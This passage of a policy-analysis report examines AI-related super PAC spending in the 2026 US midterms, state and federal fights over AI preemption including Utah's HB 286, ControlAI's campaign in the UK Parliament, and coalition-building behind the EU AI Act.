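| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
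| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Republicans lost six of these seven races, regardless of whether the industry, its safety-minded rivals or conservatives had spent money for or against them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but the candidate its own network backed in Alabama also lost. Public First's results were better mainly because it had spent most of its money supporting Democrats.

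Guardrails Alliance gained an outspoken ally when Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate race. He had called AI the most important issue going into Election Day, and he wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence.

Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, describes votes for bans, moratoriums and other limits, including a ban that residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote into their city's charter. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so these places were not a random sample. The measures also didn't address testing AI models, but they help explain why industry support became awkward for candidates. Annie Andrews, a Democrat in South Carolina, won her race after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

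### Why the effect of the money is hard to isolate

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate race since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). If a group backed Republicans in close races that year, most of its candidates would have lost even if its advertisements had worked well.

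Crypto super PACs, whose methods Leading the Future copied, show how much this matters. In competitive primaries, where the party swing plays no part, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent went to winners. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, lost three out of four competitive general election races. But it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, which is why a super PAC's overall win rate means little.

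A better test would compare margins instead of wins. Suppose Republicans' margins fell by six points nationally, and a Republican with money from an AI super PAC won by four points in 2024 and lost by two in 2026. That candidate's margin fell as much as the party's. If similar Republicans without the money also lost by two, it made no visible difference. This comparison is still imperfect, because super PACs choose candidates for reasons that also affect the result. A group could test the effect of its mail more reliably by picking at random which of several similar neighborhoods received it.

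Polls can't settle the question either. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, conducted for Guardrails Alliance, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. But few voters would know about that help when the advertisements didn't mention AI. Research that Rogelberg cited in June ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. An exit poll also couldn't measure the effect of a donor voters had never heard of.

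### Did supporting both parties work?

Leading the Future supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. In October it defended backing both parties by pointing out that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate. Its spending on safe seats may also have been more useful than its losses suggest, because most of the candidates it supported there will be in Congress in January and may be willing to talk to it.

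But its money had become harder to accept. A critic in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, said that candidates who claim to favor some regulation have "lost credibility" if they take money from people who want none. Brockman withdrew the second gift partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

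Public First has a problem because its two branches ran contradictory campaigns. Koltai found that in Texas its Republican arm ran ads for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm ran ads for Colin Allred, and the ads took opposite positions on Trump. Leading the Future did the same elsewhere. The ads did not mention AI, so a winner may be grateful to a network without having promised voters anything about AI rules. Public First also has to explain to Republicans why it spent against one of their incumbents in Colorado, in a seat the party then lost. House Republicans may well remember that longer than the larger sums it spent helping others in their party.

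Guardrails Alliance drew warnings from some Democrats that opposing members of their party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, meanwhile said that Republican leaders were at odds with most Americans on AI and urged Democrats to take up the issue "boldly." That is a coherent strategy for influencing Democrats, but it gives Republican offices little reason to meet with the group.

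### Does Anthropic's $40 million compromise Public First?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and later brought its total to $40 million. It did not allow the money to be spent on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the contribution as restricted to policy education. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

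The restriction matters less than it appears to. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to divide it equally between policy work and elections. If a company then gives it $5 million for policy work only, the nonprofit can spend its original $10 million on elections. This would double its election spending from $5 million to $10 million, even though none of the company's money would go to elections.

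Critics may still overstate Anthropic's share of the funding. Citation Needed says the company is the network's main funder, but by the end of June, Anthropic's known gifts came to $20 million of the $80 million Public First said it had raised. The other donors remain secret, so an official cannot tell whether they are independent of Anthropic or include its employees and investors. Publishing their names would do more for the group's credibility than the restriction does.

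Campaign Legal Center calls both Anthropic and OpenAI "Big AI" because each has a financial interest in how the government regulates it, which is a fair standard for judging donors.

Anthropic's gift probably reduces trust in Public First somewhat in both parties. Republicans close to Trump see Anthropic as an opponent, and left populists want Democrats to refuse all money from AI companies. But without the gift, Public First would have had much less to spend on persuading either party.

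### Preparing for a divided government

Leading the Future had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign. Its language has become more like its opponents'. Vlasto spoke of "guardrails" in June, and by October the group was addressing anyone "serious about safety". The group may be trying to reach the Democrats who will run Congress, but dropping its demand for preemption would be a more convincing concession.

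Rogelberg suggested that a slow Congress helps Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws helps Anthropic and Public First. The two usually occur together, so the industry network still needs a federal law. From January, it will need Democratic committee chairs to write one that Trump would sign.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together can get further with Democrats alone than Public First can, because Democrats will be able to open investigations and block nominees without Republican votes. Public First wants binding rules, which will need votes from at least four Republican senators, so the Republicans it supported still matter. Its spokesperson said shortly before the election that the group was still trying to support "strong advocates for AI regulation."

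## Do the same strategies work in US state capitals and in other countries?

The same strategies work only partly outside Washington. Advocates have won supporters from several parties in state capitals and in London, as they have in Congress. But in Utah and Britain those supporters could not get a frontier AI law passed, because the governing party's leaders control which bills get a vote. In the European Union, where no single party has that control, binding rules passed in 2024.

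### The state lawmakers' letters

In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 260 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The signers came from all 50 states and were split almost evenly between the parties. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists five organizers: ARI, Encode, the Transparency Coalition, Common Sense, and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The last two are best known for their work on children and media.

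The organizers chose their lead signers well. President Trump had praised Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, a month earlier for supporting the Take It Down Act, so it was hard to call the letter an attack on the president. Liz Larson led the Democrats in South Dakota's Senate, where they are a small minority.

That November, ARI announced a second letter, this time against putting preemption in the annual defense bill. The headline of MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives 290 signers, but the party figures below it add up to 280: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. The Republican share had dropped from half on the first letter to 37%. One likely reason is that the organizers had only about a week after learning of the plan. Another is that opposing preemption increasingly meant opposing the White House.

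A third letter, in June 2026, opposed the draft Great American AI Act and had 203 signers from 42 states. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that only 51 of them had signed the first letter. ARI listed the names without party labels.

The country has about 7,400 state legislators, and less than 4% of them signed even the first letter. Signing was also an easy choice for those who did, because they were defending their own power to make laws. The letters are good evidence that ARI can find Republicans who share a particular interest with it, but weaker evidence that those Republicans trust it on anything else.

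The third letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also overstated its case. It said the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. That was fair for some of the laws it listed, such as those on training models with copyrighted work, but wrong about frontier safety, where the draft would have required outside audits and incident reports. A congressional aide who had read the draft would have had reason to be more skeptical of ARI's next letter.

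### Utah's AI transparency bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If a chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably use it, its developer would also have needed a child protection plan.

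Two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, supported the bill. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, emphasized children but also mentioned severe risks to public safety, and the bill had separate duties for each. Bills framed around child safety often leave out catastrophic risk, but this one included it. The announcement also cited a poll in which 90% of Utah voters supported safety protocols for AI developers, though the question, as the announcement described it, didn't mention any cost.

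A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times over about two weeks, but a source told Axios they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

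The bill never got a vote in the full House. The dated log in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, a page from the bill tracker PRIA, shows that the House set it aside on February 5, a week before the memo. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, had it set aside a few days after the memo. The log's date means the memo cannot have caused the first delay, although the earlier calls might have. The memo probably helped keep the bill from coming back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

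House Speaker Mike Schultz gave his own reason, saying he could understand the administration's concern about states writing national security rules into their laws (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was arguing at the time that states should lead on AI policy. That states' rights argument had helped defeat the federal moratorium, but it was not enough to save the Utah bill.

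The main difference is that the White House's allies needed Congress to pass legislation in July 2025, while in Utah they only needed legislators to do nothing. Republicans have large majorities in both of Utah's chambers, so a few Republican leaders could stop the bill even if Democrats supported it.

White House pressure may not be the whole explanation, because another of Fiefia's bills also failed, even though the memo did not mention it and Schultz had promised to move it forward. That bill would have set rules for companion chatbots and did not require frontier safety plans. It passed the House 68 to 1 but lost in the Senate, 12 to 15, according to the Better Utah Institute's vote record. Some senators may have had doubts about AI rules in general, even rules to protect children.

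ARI's president, Brad Carson, responded by accusing David Sacks by name of steamrolling state laws, and some of the bill's supporters in Utah put up billboards against Sacks. Carson is a former Democratic congressman, so his complaint was unlikely to move Utah's Republican leaders. Fifty Republican state lawmakers were better messengers when they wrote to Trump that such bills were consistent with conservative principles. But Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported their letter on March 6, the day Utah's session ended.

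Florida had a similar result that week. An AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, also a Republican, refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

After defying the White House, Fiefia still won his Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He had criticized AI super PAC money during the campaign. Many things affect a primary, so his win does not prove that voters rewarded him for HB 286. In September, Cox asked Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, as Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*. Both had been central to Fiefia's bill.

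Fiefia said after the session that he would refine the bill with industry. Whether a new version could survive depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing most of the duties in HB 286, while Lori Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, started briefing British lawmakers in November 2024. Its staff contact members of both houses, often without an introduction, then meet them individually and ask them to support a public statement. It also gives the public online tools for writing to their representatives. The group says in *ControlAI's Work in the UK* that it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

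The statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour member can sign without going against party policy.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign by July 2026. The names on its *Campaign Statement* include Anneliese Dodds of Labour, John Whittingdale of the Conservatives, and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign.

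These results are evidence against the advice not to lead with extinction. ControlAI talks about extinction in the first meeting, and many politicians still agree to be named. But a private briefing lasts much longer than an advertisement, and the politicians who accept a briefing may already be curious or worried. The campaign also does not show how the same politicians would have responded to a briefing about jobs or children.

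The number of supporters is also less impressive than it looks. The two houses have more than 1,400 members, and fewer than one in ten has signed. Members of the Lords never face voters, and an opposition MP loses little by asking the government to keep its promise. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who signed, had been minister for AI in a government that chose not to legislate. A signature from a Labour MP in a marginal seat would be stronger evidence of commitment.

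The campaign has had little effect on policy. ControlAI drafted a full bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. It also worked with Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. But in July 2026, two years after Labour took office, the campaign was still asking the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat.

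British governments usually have a majority in the House of Commons and control most of its time. Party managers, known as whips, expect the governing party's members to vote with the government. A hundred backbenchers from several parties can embarrass ministers, but they have much less power to force a vote than four Republican senators will have in Washington next year.

### Sunak's advisers and the change to Labour

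In September 2023, Politico reported that people and organizations with ties to effective altruism were helping to shift the focus of Rishi Sunak's government in Britain toward extreme risks from AI. Critics said this drew attention away from present harms and suited the large AI companies. Politico made a very similar charge about US congressional fellows a month later.

The timing gave it some support. Sunak's government had published a light-touch plan for AI in March 2023, and by the fall he was warning of catastrophe and preparing to host an international summit. But between the plan and the summit, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a public warning about extinction, as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) recounts. Sunak could have changed course because of that warning, the advisers or both.

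The criticism did little lasting damage. Labour kept the AI Safety Institute that Sunak had created, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare Sunak's summit, later wrote Labour's plan for AI and economic growth. The Trump administration, by contrast, quickly revoked Biden's testing order.

Donors to AI safety groups still attract notice in Britain. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* mentions that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs ControlAI. Former ministers from both main parties have supported its campaign anyway, probably because neither party came to associate effective altruism with the other. Labour's shift to putting economic growth ahead of new AI laws hurt safety groups more than any links to effective altruism did.

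### Coalitions in Brussels

The European Parliament has 720 members in eight political groups. After the 2024 election, the largest group, the center-right European People's Party, had 188 seats, and the center-left Socialists and Democrats had 136. Even together they were short of a majority. Support from two parties would be an achievement in Washington, but nearly every law in the European Parliament needs at least three groups.

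In the European Parliament, a party can lose a dispute over part of a bill and still vote with the majority for the whole, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The Act's two lead negotiators in Parliament were Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. In June 2023 the European People's Party tried to add police exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition in public places. It lost, but most of its members still voted for the whole text, which passed by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions.

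Parliament then had to negotiate with the national governments, which won back some of the police exceptions. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models behind chatbots. The French company Mistral had lobbied against such rules, and French officials hoped it would compete with American developers. President Emmanuel Macron's party belonged to the Renew group, as did Tudorache, who was negotiating for binding rules. Nationality and industrial policy predicted their positions better than party did.

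The final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, and passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. A policy group in Brussels therefore needs allies in several party groups and several national capitals. A Washington group might hire one person from the left and one from the right, but that would help a Brussels group little in Paris or Berlin.

### Which differences matter most?

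| Place | Who can stop a bill | Outside money in elections | Leading AI developers based there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 41 senators, the leaders of either chamber, or the president unless Congress overrides a veto | Unlimited | Most of the world's |
| Utah | Leaders of the Republican majority | Unlimited | None |
| Britain | The government, if it has a Commons majority | Capped | Google DeepMind |
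| European Union | A majority of Parliament, or enough national governments | Varies by country | Mistral |

Party control over the agenda seems to matter most. Frontier AI bills stalled in both Utah and Britain, although Utah has no leading AI developer and British law caps campaign spending and bans paid political advertising on television and radio. So neither local companies nor election money is necessary for a bill to stall. California passed a transparency law even though it has many of the largest AI companies and no limit on outside spending.

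The number of parties affects how an advocacy group builds support. In a two-party system, each party can gain by turning an issue against the other, as happened with effective altruism. In the European Parliament, which has eight political groups, such attacks are riskier because a group may need its opponent's votes later to form a majority. That may have helped the AI Act pass, but the European Commission had also proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the industry's lobbying on AI. A new EU law could face much stronger opposition.

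Campaign finance law mainly affects how groups can threaten or reward politicians. Deseret News (2026) reported that Public First's Republican super PAC spent nearly $880,000 in one week on Representative Celeste Maloy's primary in Utah. Five months later, Maloy was the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act outline. The super PAC may have backed her because of views she already held, rather than influencing those views. No British group could legally spend that much to help one candidate for Parliament.

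The presence of large companies affects the arguments more than the outcome. Utah's Republican leaders worried that rules on AI development would drive companies out of the country, while French officials wanted to protect a national champion. British ministers, by contrast, would mostly be regulating American companies. City AM reports that ControlAI's supporters urged Prime Minister Keir Starmer to resist pressure from the United States.
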